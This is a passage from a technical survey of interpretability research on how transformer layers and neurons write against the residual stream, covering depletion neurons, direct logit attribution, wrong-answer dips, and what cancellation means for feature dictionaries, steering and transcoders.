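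However, the amount of overlap depended on the dictionary. When the autoencoder had to read and write each feature along the same direction, with a fixed length and no bias, features that were often active together ended up nearly at right angles to each other. The activations were the same in both cases, so the overlap between dictionary features does not depend only on the language model. Costa and Tolooshams also stress that a positive interaction only lengthens the reconstructed vector and need not make it more accurate or improve the model's behaviour.

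To test whether the overlap helps, researchers would have to intervene in the language model itself. They could find two features that often occur together and a later component that reads one of them, then remove only the other feature's contribution to what the component reads. If the overlap is useful, the loss should rise on ordinary text, including passages where only one of the features is present.

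## How common opposing writes are in larger models

To show that one write usefully cancels another, researchers have to remove the cancellation and measure the loss. No one appears to have done this systematically across a whole language model. Existing studies instead measure how often writes oppose one another or the stream, which can show that opposition is widespread but not that training selected it. Patrawala and colleagues, for example, found consistent opposition between neighbouring layers in five of seven model families. Other researchers have compared the direction each neuron reads with the direction it writes, each layer's write with the whole residual stream, and the components that raise a token's logit with those that lower it.

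### Neurons that oppose what they read

Elhage and colleagues based their conjecture about erasure partly on neurons that write nearly the opposite of what they read. In *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality*, Gerstner and Schütze (2025) looked for such neurons in 12 models with 0.5 to 9 billion parameters, including versions of Llama, Gemma, Qwen2.5, Mistral and OLMo. They used only the weights, so they could classify every neuron without running the models on any text.

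The neurons in these models are *gated*, which means that they read two directions instead of one. If $x$ is the normalised stream, a neuron adds

$$\text{Swish}(w_{\text{gate}} \cdot x)\,(w_{\text{in}} \cdot x)\,w_{\text{out}},$$

where Swish is a smooth relative of the ReLU. (Gemma uses a very similar function.) When the gate reading is clearly positive, the cosine between $w_{\text{in}}$ and $w_{\text{out}}$ determines what the neuron does to the direction it reads. An *enrichment neuron* has a positive cosine and adds more of that direction. A *depletion neuron* has a negative cosine and removes some of it.

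Suppose $w_{\text{in}}$ is $(1, 0)$, $w_{\text{out}}$ is $(-0.8, 0.6)$ and Swish returns 0.2. If the reading along $w_{\text{in}}$ is 3, the neuron's activation is 0.6 and it writes $(-0.48, 0.36)$, which lowers the reading to 2.52. If the reading is −3, the activation is −0.6 and the neuron writes $(0.48, -0.36)$, which raises the reading to −2.52. This depletion neuron moves the reading towards zero whether it is positive or negative.

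Gerstner and Schütze treated a cosine as clearly different from zero if its magnitude was above 0.5. They call an enrichment or depletion neuron *conditional* if its gate direction is roughly at right angles to its output, so that something else in the stream has to switch it on. In Llama-3.2-3B, which they consider representative, 25% of neurons wrote along a direction that they also read, with the share reaching 50% in layers 7 to 11 of 28. More than 80% of these neurons were conditional enrichment neurons. The other types that write along their own inputs, including both kinds of depletion neuron, therefore together make up less than 5% of the model's neurons.

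Weaker opposition is more common. In all 12 models, the median cosine between $w_{\text{in}}$ and $w_{\text{out}}$ was positive in the early and middle layers and negative near the end, so more than half of the neurons in those late layers write at least slightly against $w_{\text{in}}$. In the last three layers of Llama-3.2-3B, a separate cluster of neurons comes close to the pure depletion pattern. OLMo also has a cluster of conditional depletion neurons in its middle layers.

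Gerstner and Schütze suggest that the late depletion neurons clean up the residual stream before the model makes its prediction, but they have not tested this by ablating the neurons. The idea would fit a four-stage account of language models that *Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?* (2026) summarises, in which the last stage suppresses irrelevant features.

GPT-2 seems to have the opposite arrangement. According to Gerstner and Schütze, an earlier study found GPT-2's depletion neurons mostly in the early layers, and another found early neurons in OPT, a model from 2022, that detect particular tokens and then suppress them. GPT-2 and OPT have neurons without gates. Size probably doesn't explain the difference, because the gated models follow the same pattern from 0.5 billion to 9 billion parameters. The gates may not fully explain it either, because GPT-2 and OPT also differ from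 the gated models in their training data and other parts of their design.

Classifying neurons by their weights doesn't show how often or how strongly they fire, or whether any earlier component wrote the direction they remove. A neuron can also behave differently from its label, because Swish returns a small negative number when the gate reading is negative, which reverses the neuron's effect. Gerstner and Schütze describe a depletion neuron in OLMo-7B whose output direction corresponds to the word "again". After the word "once", where "again" is a plausible continuation, the gate reading is slightly negative and the neuron makes "again" *more* likely.

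Depletion can also introduce a word, as another neuron in OLMo-7B does. It fires when the stream points away from "these" but towards words such as "nowadays", and it then writes "these", as the start of "these days". This cancels a vector pointing away from "these" in the stream, but it promotes a new candidate in the output. Gerstner and Schütze chose these examples because they were easy to interpret, and all of them are in the last few layers, so they may not be typical.

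### Layers that oppose the stream

Csordás and colleagues measured opposition while a model was processing text. In Llama 3.1 70B, most layers in the first half write against the stream they read, while layers in the second half mostly strengthen it. This change coincides with a drop in the length of the layers' writes relative to the stream. The writes become much shorter around the middle of the network and grow again only in the last few layers. Csordás and colleagues report this drop in relative length for both the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 3 families.

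They found that skipping a layer in the second half had little effect on the writes of later layers but changed the model's prediction about as much as skipping an earlier layer did. They conclude that the later layers work largely independently of one another and refine the prediction. If so, the layers that oppose the stream are mainly those whose results other layers use.

In *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?*, Hu, Zhou and Zhang (2025) repeated the measurement on Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters and found the same sequence of signs. To compare models, they averaged the cosines for whole layers, attention blocks and MLPs, then recorded the layer at which this average turned from negative to positive. The table gives that layer's position as a share of the network's depth for the chat versions. HellaSwag tests everyday reasoning, GSM8K contains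 school maths problems, and AIME24 contains maths competition problems.

| Parameters | Layers | HellaSwag | GSM8K | AIME24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 28 | 0.61 | 0.75 | 0.71 |
| 7 billion | 28 | 0.64 | 0.75 | 0.68 |
| 14 billion | 48 | 0.58 | 0.69 | 0.65 |
| 32 billion | 64 | 0.69 | 0.73 | 0.69 |

The change happens at a similar relative depth in every model, so larger models have more layers in the opposing part but not a clearly larger share of their layers. The two smallest models have the same number of layers, and the change occurs at almost the same point in both, even though one has more than four times as many parameters. In these models the change is closer to two-thirds of the way through, whereas Hu and colleagues place it near the middle. Layer correction also fades out roughly two-thirds of the way through the models that Patrawala and colleagues studied.

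Training a model to reason at length does not seem to affect where the change occurs. Hu and colleagues also tested versions of Qwen2.5 trained on long chains of reasoning from DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model. In these versions, the change occurred between 56% and 73% of the way through the network, and Hu and colleagues found no significant difference from the other models.

The position of the change does not measure how strongly the earlier layers oppose the stream. If every cosine in a network doubled, the sign would still change at the same layer. The average can also be unstable. For one 7-billion-parameter model specialised in maths, the change came at 0.43 on the school maths problems and at 0.61 on the other two tests.

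### What a cosine leaves out

Hinostroza, Toro Icarte and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Layer Relevance in Large Language Models Beyond Cosine Similarity*, argue that cosines are a poor guide to what layers do. They criticize a score that researchers use to decide which layers they can delete from a model. The score is 1 minus the cosine between the stream before and after a layer, so a layer that barely changes the stream's direction scores near zero and appears dispensable.

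A transformer can provably answer every question in a dataset correctly and yet get every one wrong after losing the layer with the lowest score. A small change to the stream can matter this much if later layers amplify it. In practice, the correlation between a layer's score and the accuracy lost by removing it was moderate in Pythia (0.46, ignoring its sign) and weak in Mistral (0.23) and OLMo (0.15). One layer in OLMo had a low score, but removing it cut accuracy by 66% on average.

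They also ranked 28 layers in each model by score and by lost accuracy, and the two ranks differed in 93.8% of cases. This is a strict measure, because it counts even a difference of one place as an error. Random rankings would differ in 96.4% of cases, so the score is hardly better than chance at finding a layer's exact rank.

The deletion score uses the cosine between a layer's input and output, whereas Csordás and colleagues used the cosine between the layer's write and the stream. Suppose the stream has length 10 and a layer adds a vector of length 1 pointing exactly against it. The cosine between the write and the stream is −1, the strongest opposition possible. But the stream only shrinks to 9 and keeps its direction, so the cosine between the layer's input and output is 1 and the deletion score is zero. The criticism therefore doesn't refute the finding that early layers oppose the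 stream, but it does make it risky to infer from a cosine how much that opposition matters. For example, removing one layer of Mistral raised accuracy by about 25% on a set of maths problems and lowered it by about 6% on a set of coding problems, although the layer's cosine score didn't indicate any such difference between tasks.

### Why neurons and layers seem to disagree

In the first half of the network, neurons' weights show that they mostly add to what they read, while layers mostly write against the residual stream. This apparent conflict can't be explained by differences between the models studied, since the studies of neuron weights and those of layer writes both included 7-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5.

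Part of the explanation is that the two measures compare a write with different things. The neuron measure compares it with the one direction that the neuron reads, which may be a small part of the stream. The layer measure compares the sum of all the writes with everything in the stream. Suppose the stream is $5p + q + s$, where $p$, $q$ and $s$ are at right angles and have length 1. One neuron reads $q$ and writes $0.8q + 0.6r$, where $r$ is a new direction at right angles to the others. It is an enrichment neuron. Another neuron reads $s$ and writes $-p$. It is not a depletion neuron, because it does not read $p$. Together they write

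$$-p + 0.8q + 0.6r,$$

which has a cosine of −0.57 with the stream. The layer strongly opposes the stream even though it contains no depletion neurons.

The gates may also contribute, because an enrichment neuron whose gate reading is slightly negative acts as a weak depletion neuron. For example, if the gate reading is −1, Swish returns −0.27. With $w_{\text{in}} = (1, 0)$, $w_{\text{out}} = (0.8, 0.6)$ and a reading of 3 along $w_{\text{in}}$, the neuron writes about $(-0.65, -0.49)$ and lowers that reading to 2.35. Swish never goes below about −0.28, which limits each effect, but thousands could add up. Researchers could check this by summing the writes of neurons with negative gate readings and comparing the total with the stream.

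Two other differences probably matter less. A layer's write includes the output of its attention block, which the neuron weights leave out, but Patrawala and colleagues found that MLPs account for most of the opposition between neighbouring layers. The neuron measure also weights every neuron equally, whereas a few strongly firing neurons can determine most of what a layer writes on a given token.

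### Opposing contributions to the output

Direct logit attribution is another way to look for opposing writes. *Through the Looking Glass* (Oskin, 2026) applied it to 18 models, six of which Oskin trained himself. The other 12 had between 124 million and 7 billion parameters and included GPT-2, Gemma-3, Llama-3.2, Qwen2.5 and Mistral. He treated each neuron as a component and split each attention head into its *channels*, the individual numbers it computes before writing to the stream. He then scored each component's direct contribution to the logit of the predicted token, using only tokens to which the model gave a probability of at least 30%.

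Let $P$ be the sum of the positive contributions and $Q$ the total size of the negative ones. The net contribution is

$$N = P - Q.$$

Across the 18 models, the median value of $Q$ was seven times $N$. Oskin's main text makes clear that this compares the opposing contributions with the net. The abstract describes them as seven times "the mass carrying" the token, which could suggest a comparison with the positive contributions, but the net could not then be positive. When $Q$ is seven times $N$, $P$ is eight times $N$, so the opposing contributions cancel seven eighths of the supporting ones.

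Researchers usually describe which components produce a prediction by ranking them and counting how many it takes to reach 90% of the total. With this much cancellation, the count depends on which total they use. Suppose that two components contribute +0.6 and +0.4, seventy contribute +0.1 each and seventy contribute −0.1 each. The net total is 1, and the two largest components are enough to reach 90% of it. The positive contributions add up to 8, and reaching 90% of that takes 64 components. If we ignore signs, the total is 15 and reaching 90% takes 127 components. The table compares this example with Oskin's main model, which has the same architecture as GPT-2 small and 46,080 components.

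| Total | Value in the example | Components needed in the example | Components needed in Oskin's model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Net | 1 | 2 | 53 |
| Positive contributions only | 8 | 64 | 11,974 |
| All contributions, ignoring signs | 15 | 127 | 23,971 |

Oskin argues that the count based on the net is correct, and that a prediction therefore depends on dozens of components rather than thousands. In the 12 models trained by others, this count ranged from 31 to 330, compared with 3,291 to 210,394 when he ignored signs.

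Many small contributions of either sign are enough to produce heavy cancellation at the output, even if components are not responding to one another. If 46,080 contributions had equal sizes and random signs, the negative ones would typically add up to more than 100 times the net. The predicted token has the highest of about 50,000 logits, which makes its net unusually large, but the ratio would still be about 25. The measured ratio for Oskin's model is 20. This comparison is rough because real contributions vary in size, which lowers the ratio that chance would produce.

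Writes that are nearly orthogonal can also make contributions of opposite sign to a logit. For example, the vectors $(0.1, 1, 0)$ and $(-0.1, 0, 1)$ have a cosine of about −0.01, but they cancel completely in a token's logit if its output direction is $(1, 0, 0)$. This measure therefore covers more than the opposing writes in GELU-4L or between neighbouring layers.

### Is the opposition upkeep?

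Oskin thinks most of the cancelling contributions come from carrying information between layers and keeping the residual stream organised so that many features can share it, rather than from anything specific to the token. This work pushes every token's logit slightly up and down, and the effects mostly cancel.

Oskin's main evidence is that a fixed linear map for each layer can predict much of what the layer writes from the stream that enters it. He fitted the maps on some text and tested them on other text. In his main model, the map accounted for 74% of the typical layer's write, and when he replaced a single layer's write with the map's prediction, the model still predicted the same token a median of 92% of the time. The 74% is a share of the write's length; as a share of squared length, which is more commonly reported, it is about 55%. He reports this measurement for only two of the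 small models he trained, so it is not known whether the result holds for the 7-billion-parameter models.

This kind of upkeep could also be deliberate interference. A layer that always removes a certain direction is applying a fixed linear map, and Patrawala and colleagues found that layers nearly fully reverse some directions in the previous layer's write. If keeping the stream organised involves cancelling old vectors, and the loss would rise without that cancellation, then it meets the definition even though it is not aimed at any particular token.

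Some of the opposition cannot be a response to earlier writes, because it is the same at every position. Oskin split each component's activation into its average over many positions and its deviation from that average. The averages accounted for about three-quarters of both the positive and the negative contributions in his main model, half in GPT-2 and a quarter in the Gemma-3 and Qwen2.5 models he tested. A constant contribution fails the dependence test, though it may still be useful as a fixed adjustment to how likely each token is.

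Oskin also looked for components that suppress a particular wrong answer. In each of six models, he took 100 pairs of positions in ordinary text where the last four tokens were the same but the model confidently predicted different next tokens. It might predict "bank" at the first position and "river" at the second. The components at the second position did not oppose the losing token, "bank" in this example, more than they opposed other plausible tokens. In GPT-2, the negative contributions to the losing token were 0.86 times as large as the positive ones, compared with 0.88 for another plausible token. Removing the eight components that most opposed the losing token raised its logit by 1.6, and doing the same for the other token raised its logit by 1.8.

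This result and the evidence that L10H7 in GPT-2 small suppresses particular tokens can both be correct if targeted suppression is rare compared with the general opposition that every token receives. L10H7 acts on words that the model is about to repeat, and it matters most on a small share of tokens. Oskin did not select his pairs for repeated words, and a median over 100 pairs would hide an effect confined to a few of them. Splitting each head into 64 channels also divides a suppressing head's contribution into small pieces.

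### The case against dividing by the net

When Oskin divides by the net, he assumes the opposition is not part of the explanation. Suppose a copying head adds 3 to a token's logit and a suppressing head subtracts 2, for a net of 1. The copying head alone supplies three times the net, so the count stops at one component and leaves out the suppressing head, even though the logit would be three times as high without it.

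The net can also be close to zero, which makes any ratio that divides by it unstable. If $P$ is 8 and $Q$ is 7, the opposition is seven times the net. If $Q$ rises to 7.5, it is 15 times the net. In one of Oskin's training runs, four attention channels wrote nearly the same large vectors at every position. These vectors dominated the sum, so one or two components seemed to account for each prediction. When he removed the constant part of every component's write, the count rose to 94. Oskin also cites Chen and colleagues, who found that dividing by a signed total at every step of a longer calculation made their rankings no better than chance.

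Oskin therefore tested his accounting by intervening on the models. Removing the 13 highest-ranked components typically changed his main model's prediction, while removing 13 at random rarely did. He also searched for small sets of components that could produce the prediction with every other component at that position set to zero. The typical set had 8 components in his main model and between 2 and 16 in the 12 models trained by others. Random sets of the same size never produced the prediction.

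These experiments are good evidence that a few components can produce a confident prediction, but weaker evidence that the opposition is irrelevant. Setting nearly everything to zero removes both the opposition and the support it normally cancels, so it cannot show what would happen if only the opposition disappeared. Oskin also tried replacing the removed outputs with those of his linear maps instead of zeros. He again found small sets, with a median of 18 components compared with 16 for zeros in a matching search. This keeps the residual stream closer to normal, but the maps may reproduce part of the opposition.

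In Oskin's tests, a prediction also counts as unchanged if the most likely token stays the same. The head in the copy suppression example lowers the average loss, but the most likely token is "love" with or without it, so the head would count as unnecessary. A better test would remove the negative contributions that vary with the context, leave the positive ones in place and measure the loss on ordinary text.

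The positive contributions involve cancellation too. *Off-Axis, On Purpose* (2026), an earlier paper by Oskin, reports that the MLP writes that build the prediction typically point about 55 degrees away from the stream's final direction. Two such writes could be $(0.57, 0.82)$ and $(0.57, -0.82)$, where the first entry is the component in the direction of the answer. Their sum is $(1.14, 0)$, which points at the answer because the second entries cancel. As with the neurons in modular addition, random directions would also produce much of this cancellation, so the result doesn't show that the cancellation is learned.

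### Wrong answers in the middle layers

Another possible sign of opposition is that a model favours a wrong answer partway through the network and the right one later. In *Wrong Before Right*, Deng (2026) looked for this in 17 models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. He wrote 278 pairs of prompts that differed only in a detail that reversed the right answer, such as a negation. After each layer, he applied the model's final output step to the residual stream and measured which of two answers it favoured. Comparing the two prompts in a pair removes any general preference for one of the answers.

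In the middle layers, the preference often moved towards the wrong answer before the late layers reversed it. Deng calls this a "wrong-dip". Applying a network's final output step to its middle layers can be misleading, so he also copied the stream from a middle layer into a neutral prompt and checked whether it pushed the model towards the wrong answer. It did in the 12 Qwen2.5 models he tested most fully. For Llama, however, applying the final output step gave a dip of 0.72, while copying the stream gave only 0.023.

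Deng then weakened the last 15% of layers. Removing their contributions entirely from a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model lowered accuracy on the negation task only from 98% to 95%. The answers that changed were mostly those with a large dip, with 11% changing in the third of prompts with the largest dips and none in the third with the smallest. On a second task, which tests who did what to whom, the figures were 29.3% and 3.4%. The late layers therefore correct some answers, but most answers on the negation task don't need the correction.

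This correction can happen without vectors cancelling. Suppose the middle layers give the wrong answer a logit of 3 and the right answer a logit of 2. Late layers could subtract 3 from the wrong answer's logit, which would be suppression, or they could add 3 to the right answer's logit and leave the other unchanged. Either way, the right answer ends up ahead by 2. Deng measured only the difference between the two logits, so his results cannot distinguish these cases. Applying direct logit attribution to the late layers for each answer separately would show how much of the correction comes from opposing writes.

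At least on this task, models also don't seem to need to favour the wrong answer first and correct it in later layers. Deng fine-tuned models with a penalty for favouring the wrong answer in the middle layers. This reduced the dip by 67–70%, and the models still answered every held-out question correctly. Ordinary fine-tuning on the answers reached the same accuracy but made the dip up to 2.8 times as large.

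### Does opposition grow with scale?

The table summarises how far each measure extends and what it suggests about size.

| Measure | Models | Largest model (parameters) | Trend with scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons' input and output weights | 12 models from six families | 9 billion | Same pattern at every size |
| Layer writes compared with the stream | Llama 3.1 and Qwen 3 | 70 billion | No measured trend in the strength of opposition |
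| Depth at which layers stop opposing the stream | 12 versions of Qwen2.5 | 32 billion | Roughly constant share of the network |
| Positive and negative contributions to a logit | 18 models | 7 billion | More components take part in larger models, but the amount of opposition by size is unclear |
| Wrong answers in the middle layers | 17 models | 32 billion | Chat training increases them in Qwen2.5 from 3 billion parameters up, but not in every family |

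Oskin's count that ignores signs grows relative to the net count as models get larger. In Qwen2.5, it is 777 times the net count at 0.5 billion parameters, 877 times at 1.5 billion and 1,102 times at 7 billion. The ratio also rises from 627 to 752 between the two sizes of Llama-3.2. However, the ratio can rise without any increase in cancellation, simply because larger models have more components. If we split each of the small contributions in the earlier example in half, the opposition is still seven times the net, but it now takes 252 components instead of 127 to reach 90% of the total that ignores signs. Two are still enough for the net, so the ratio nearly doubles. Measuring a trend in the opposition itself would require comparing $Q/N$ across sizes.

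Deng compared each chat model with its base model and found a trend in the effect of chat training on the dip, not in the size of the dip itself. In Qwen2.5, chat training made almost no difference to the dip at 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, but increased it by 0.14 at 3 billion and by 0.18 at 32 billion. In Llama-3-8B, chat training slightly reduced the dip, and in Mistral-7B it increased it by only 0.06. The effect therefore depends on how the developer trained the model as well as on its size.

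Model families also differ in other measurements. *The Residual Stream's Effective Depth* (2026) compared the stream's states at different depths in 16 models. In 15 of them, the states were more similar than they would have been if the layers' writes were unrelated to each other. The gap was 32–44% in Qwen3.5 models, 40–41% in OLMo-2 and 21–24% in Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. This grouping suggests that design and training matter more than the number of parameters alone. Similarity between states does not measure opposition, but the result is a reason not to treat a difference between two families as an effect of scale.

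Early layers do not always oppose one another, either. *Loop-$\mu$P* (2026) measured the cosines between layers' writes in ordinary transformers with 12, 24 and 48 layers, as a comparison for a different architecture. At all three depths, early layers had positive cosines with one another, and the cosines became negative only for the last layers. The models in which Patrawala and colleagues found early opposition must therefore differ from these in something other than depth, such as their training or design details.

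The choice of activation function may be one such detail. Among the models in Oskin's set that others had trained, only OPT used the ReLU, and its contributions cancelled far less than those of any other. The contributions in the model he trained himself with the ReLU cancelled similarly little. Oskin left out Pythia, the family in which Wang found heads that cancel the right answer, because its attention blocks and MLPs run in parallel and his method assumes that they run one after the other.

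No one appears to have published any of these measurements for a model with more than 70 billion parameters, and the evidence at 70 billion comes from only ten maths problems. The pattern is stable within Qwen2.5, so larger models of the same design would probably also have a long opposing stretch. This stability is weak evidence about models with other designs.

There is even less evidence for the most capable current models. Outside researchers need access to a model's weights or internal activations to take these measurements. The study of line-breaking in Claude 3.5 Haiku showed weak writes adding up inside a commercial model, but it examined a single behaviour and did not estimate how common opposing writes are. Many of the largest open models are *mixtures of experts*, in which a component called a router selects a few of many MLPs for each token. Oskin points out that his accounting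 would give the router no credit because it writes nothing to the stream, even though it determines which MLPs write there.

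## What cancellation means for feature dictionaries and the linear representation hypothesis

Feature dictionaries describe what the residual stream holds at one layer. If the next layer removes part of it, the description is still accurate for that layer but is a poor guide to what the network does next. Patrawala and colleagues raise this problem on the basis of layer correction, the tendency of neighbouring layers to write against each other. Their argument has three premises and a conclusion:

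1. A feature dictionary describes the stream at a single layer.
2. Later layers are about to reverse some of what the stream holds there, and some writes exist only to reverse earlier ones.
3. A snapshot of one layer doesn't distinguish this temporary content from content that lasts.
4. A list of active features can therefore misstate what the network computes.

### How well the argument holds up

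Researchers commonly train a dictionary on a single layer, but they can also train one for every layer and check whether a feature active at layer 10 is still active at layer 12. This requires matching the entries of separate dictionaries, and a feature that seems to vanish may only have split into several narrower ones. *Crosscoders* avoid the matching by learning one dictionary for several layers at once.

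The amount of temporary content is also uncertain. In GELU-4L, later heads remove most of what one early head writes. Massive activations disappear near the end of many models, but they occupy only a few entries of the stream. The evidence that layers completely reverse some directions covers only a small part of each write. Temporary content can still matter because every component in the next layer can read a vector before it disappears, so it is correct to include that vector in a dictionary.

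A snapshot may be enough if the same directions always disappear. Massive activations occupy the same entries on every prompt, so a researcher could mark those entries as temporary for all prompts. More generally, if $d$ is a feature's unit direction and $J$ is the next layer's Jacobian, then $d \cdot Jd$ estimates how much of the feature the layer adds or removes. A value near −1 means the layer removes nearly all of the feature. This test also needs the next layer, but not another dictionary. Context-dependent reversals are harder to predict. For example, whether "hundred" survives at the token "202" may depend on earlier tokens, which the next layer reads from other positions.

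A defender of dictionaries could accept all three premises and reply that a dictionary lists what the network represents, not what it computes. This is a good reply, but it means that researchers can't explain an output just by pointing to the features that were active beforehand, which is a common use of dictionaries. An active feature is only a possible cause, and researchers have to intervene on it to find out whether it had an effect.

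### A vector that leaves no trace

Suppose that layer 3 writes $2v$, where $v$ has length 1, and layer 5 writes $-2v$. A dictionary trained on the stream that layer 4 reads lists $v$ with an activation of 2. A dictionary trained on the stream that layer 6 reads doesn't list $v$, just as if layer 3 had never written it. If a neuron in layer 4 read $v$ and wrote another vector, the layer 6 dictionary lists that vector but not the $v$ that caused it. If an attention head in layer 4 copied $v$ to a later position, the only trace of $v$ is at that position.

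The layer 6 dictionary would miss the pair of writes even if it had an entry for each. A sparse autoencoder's activations can't be negative, so it needs separate entries for $v$ and $-v$. Activating both entries at 2 units would reconstruct the stream correctly, but so would leaving both at zero. Training penalises the total size of the activations, which is 4 units in the first case and zero in the second, so it favours representing only the net result.

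Researchers can also train a dictionary on what each layer writes. It would list $v$ at layer 3 and $-v$ at layer 5 as separate entries, possibly with unrelated labels. Researchers usually label an entry by looking at the text that activates it. If $v$ represents "million", a component that removes $v$ may activate on much of the same text as one that writes it, so both entries could get labels about large numbers. Researchers would have to compare the two directions to find that their cosine is −1.

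### Three claims about linearity

The linear representation hypothesis is easy to confuse with two stronger ideas about how networks use features. It helps to separate three claims:

- *Linear representation*: the network represents concepts as directions, and an activation is a scaled sum of them.
- *Persistence*: a feature stays in the stream once a component has written it.
- *Separability*: the effect of several features together is the sum of the effects that each would have by itself.

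Cancellation is compatible with linear representation, because adding $-2v$ to remove $2v$ is a linear operation. But it isn't strong evidence for the hypothesis, because subtraction can remove any vector, whether or not the vector belongs to a set of separate feature directions. For example, a network that represents the days of the week as points on a circle can erase the point $(0.6, 0.8)$ by adding $(-0.6, -0.8)$, even though the days share two dimensions instead of each having its own direction.

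Persistence is false in the documented cases of erasure. Cancellation also counts against separability when it depends on context. If a layer always removes 90% of whatever lies along $v$, separability still holds, because each unit of $v$ has a fixed net effect of 0.1, whatever else is in the stream. In copy suppression, however, the head acts only when the model is predicting a word that has already appeared. Suppose that the prediction alone adds 3 to the word's logit, that the earlier appearance alone changes nothing, and that together they trigger a head that subtracts 2. The combined effect is 1, but the separate effects add up to 3. If the propose-and-reject hypothesis is right, this kind of context-dependent cancellation is routine.

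Hewitt makes a related point about the architecture in *How the Residual Stream is (Not) Linear*, a note that sets the linear representation hypothesis aside. Each state of the stream is the sum of the earlier writes, all with a weight of 1, so it is linear in those writes. Hewitt argues that this linearity is of little use to researchers, because later writes depend on earlier ones. If an experimenter adds $v$ at layer 10, every layer between there and layer 20 reads a different stream and may write something different, so the state at layer 20 is not simply the old state plus $v$. A network without residual connections is linear in the same weak sense, with a weight of 1 on the latest layer's output and 0 on all the earlier ones.

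Cancellation is one way later writes can change. When Patrawala and colleagues lengthened the earlier write, the opposition between neighbouring layers grew almost linearly, so cancellation can be fairly predictable. But this is an experimental result that the architecture doesn't guarantee. Hewitt recommends judging steering and similar methods by how well they work, because the only useful linearity the architecture provides is in the last step, from the final state to the logits. Reading a middle layer with that last step assumes that the layers in between are roughly linear too.

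### Vague features

Patrawala and colleagues connect layer correction to three findings by other researchers. Many dictionary features activate on text that has little to do with their labels, a feature must be changed by a surprisingly large amount to alter a model's behaviour, and transcoders seem to produce more interpretable features than sparse autoencoders do.

For the first finding, they cite Templeton and colleagues (2024), where a language model judged more than half of the active features irrelevant or only vaguely related to the text. Layer correction could produce this result because, under the propose-and-reject hypothesis, a dictionary between two layers would also detect the candidates that the second layer is about to remove.

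However, dictionaries can be misleading even when the network has not learned to correct interference. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) points to evidence that sparse autoencoders and several other methods produce plausible-looking explanations for networks with random weights. Some of the features found in trained models may therefore reflect the input data or the method, and we shouldn't expect their labels to fit closely.

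The labels may also be misleading. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), a post on Anthropic's alignment blog, describes a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that adds "John" both in text about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and in text about the author of the fourth Gospel. An automated description based on the text that activates the neuron doesn't mention "John", so a reader might think the neuron is vague even though its output is quite specific. Dictionary features labeled from activating text could have the same problem.

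Weak activations are another possible cause. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) found in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* that the more strongly a neuron fires, the more precisely a short description can capture what it does. If this is also true of dictionary features, a survey that counts every active feature will include many poor matches.

Patrawala and colleagues didn't test their explanation on a feature dictionary, but it makes predictions that the other explanations don't. Features that fit the text badly should lie along directions that the next layer reverses. They should also be less common in GPT-2 and Phi, which have no layer correction, and in the last third of the layers in models that do. Until someone tests these predictions, layer correction is a plausible contributor to vague features but not the best-supported one.

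### Why steering takes large doses

*Steering* a model means changing its behaviour by adding a feature's direction to the stream or by fixing the feature at a chosen value. Patrawala and colleagues cite the same 2024 research as finding that effective steering can require up to ten times a feature's largest observed value. If the next layer removes 90% of what an experimenter adds along a direction, the experimenter would have to add ten times the intended amount. They also found that the opposition weakens when the earlier write is much longer than normal, so the layer could remove a smaller share of a very large addition.

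Large doses could be necessary even if there were no correction. Experimenters usually steer a model towards an output that the rest of the context makes unlikely. If the context gives the usual answer a lead of 8 logits and the feature adds 1 at its natural maximum, the dose has to be more than eight times that maximum to change the answer. Normalisation makes this harder, because a large dose also increases the divisor.

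Dictionaries may also split one mechanism among many features. In *Circuit Tracing* (Transformer Circuits Thread, 2025), Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues steered Claude 3.5 Haiku using the features of a cross-layer transcoder. To change the output, they often had to set a feature to a negative multiple of its original value instead of zero. They suspect that a feature can play the role they expect but capture only part of the mechanism. For example, if five features each add 1 to the same logit, setting one of them to zero leaves 4. Cancelling the total by changing only that feature would require setting it to −4 times its original value.

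Layer correction could also explain these results, because turning a feature off has less effect if a later layer supplies part of the missing write. But the steering method in *Circuit Tracing* prevents some of this compensation by calculating the MLP outputs for a range of layers in advance and holding them fixed, so the MLPs in that range can't respond to the intervention. Large interventions were still necessary, but layers after the range could have cancelled the change, so this is only modest evidence that correction isn't the whole explanation.

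Patrawala and colleagues suggest steering along directions that the next layer leaves unchanged. Researchers could test the role of correction by comparing these directions with ones that the next layer reverses, using vectors of the same length and with a similar direct effect on the output. If the reversed directions needed much stronger steering to produce the same result, correction would be an important cause.

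### Transcoders and sparse autoencoders

A transcoder takes an MLP's input, so it can learn a feature that detects $v$ in the residual stream and writes $-v$, whereas a sparse autoencoder is given only the vector it has to reconstruct. Patrawala and colleagues suggest this as a possible reason why Paulo and colleagues found in 2025 that transcoders were more accurate than sparse autoencoders and had more interpretable features.

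The transcoders' advantage may have a simpler explanation. Their features have to represent the conditions under which an MLP writes something, which suits labels based on activating text, whether or not any layer reverses another. An autoencoder trained on the whole stream also has a harder task, because it has to reconstruct everything earlier layers have left there, while a transcoder has to predict only one MLP's output. If layer correction were the main reason, the transcoders' advantage should be larger in Llama 3 than in GPT-2.

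If much of the difficulty comes from one layer reversing another, cross-layer transcoders should have a further advantage over per-layer ones, because their features can write to several layers. Ameisen and colleagues found that with the same training compute, cross-layer transcoders did better on some measures and about equally well on others. They also changed a feature in the real model and in each kind of replacement. Both replacements matched the direction of the real model's changes about equally well. Per-layer transcoders had smaller errors one layer later, but in the largest ones the errors built up slightly faster over several layers. These results don't suggest that ignoring links between layers is the main weakness of per-layer transcoders.

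### One feature that writes and erases

A cross-layer transcoder can represent a write and its reversal in a single feature. Suppose a feature has an activation of $a$ and writes $a\,w_\ell$ at each layer $\ell$ from its own layer $s$ onwards. Leaving out attention, its total effect on a component that reads along $r$ in a later layer $t$ is

$$a \sum_{s \le \ell < t} w_\ell \cdot r.$$

In the earlier example, $s$ is 3, $a$ is 2, $w_3$ is $v$, $w_5$ is $-v$, and the other writes are zero. A component that reads along $v$ gets 2 in layer 4 or 5 and 0 in layer 6. The feature therefore correctly describes when the vector is available, which a dictionary for one layer can't do.

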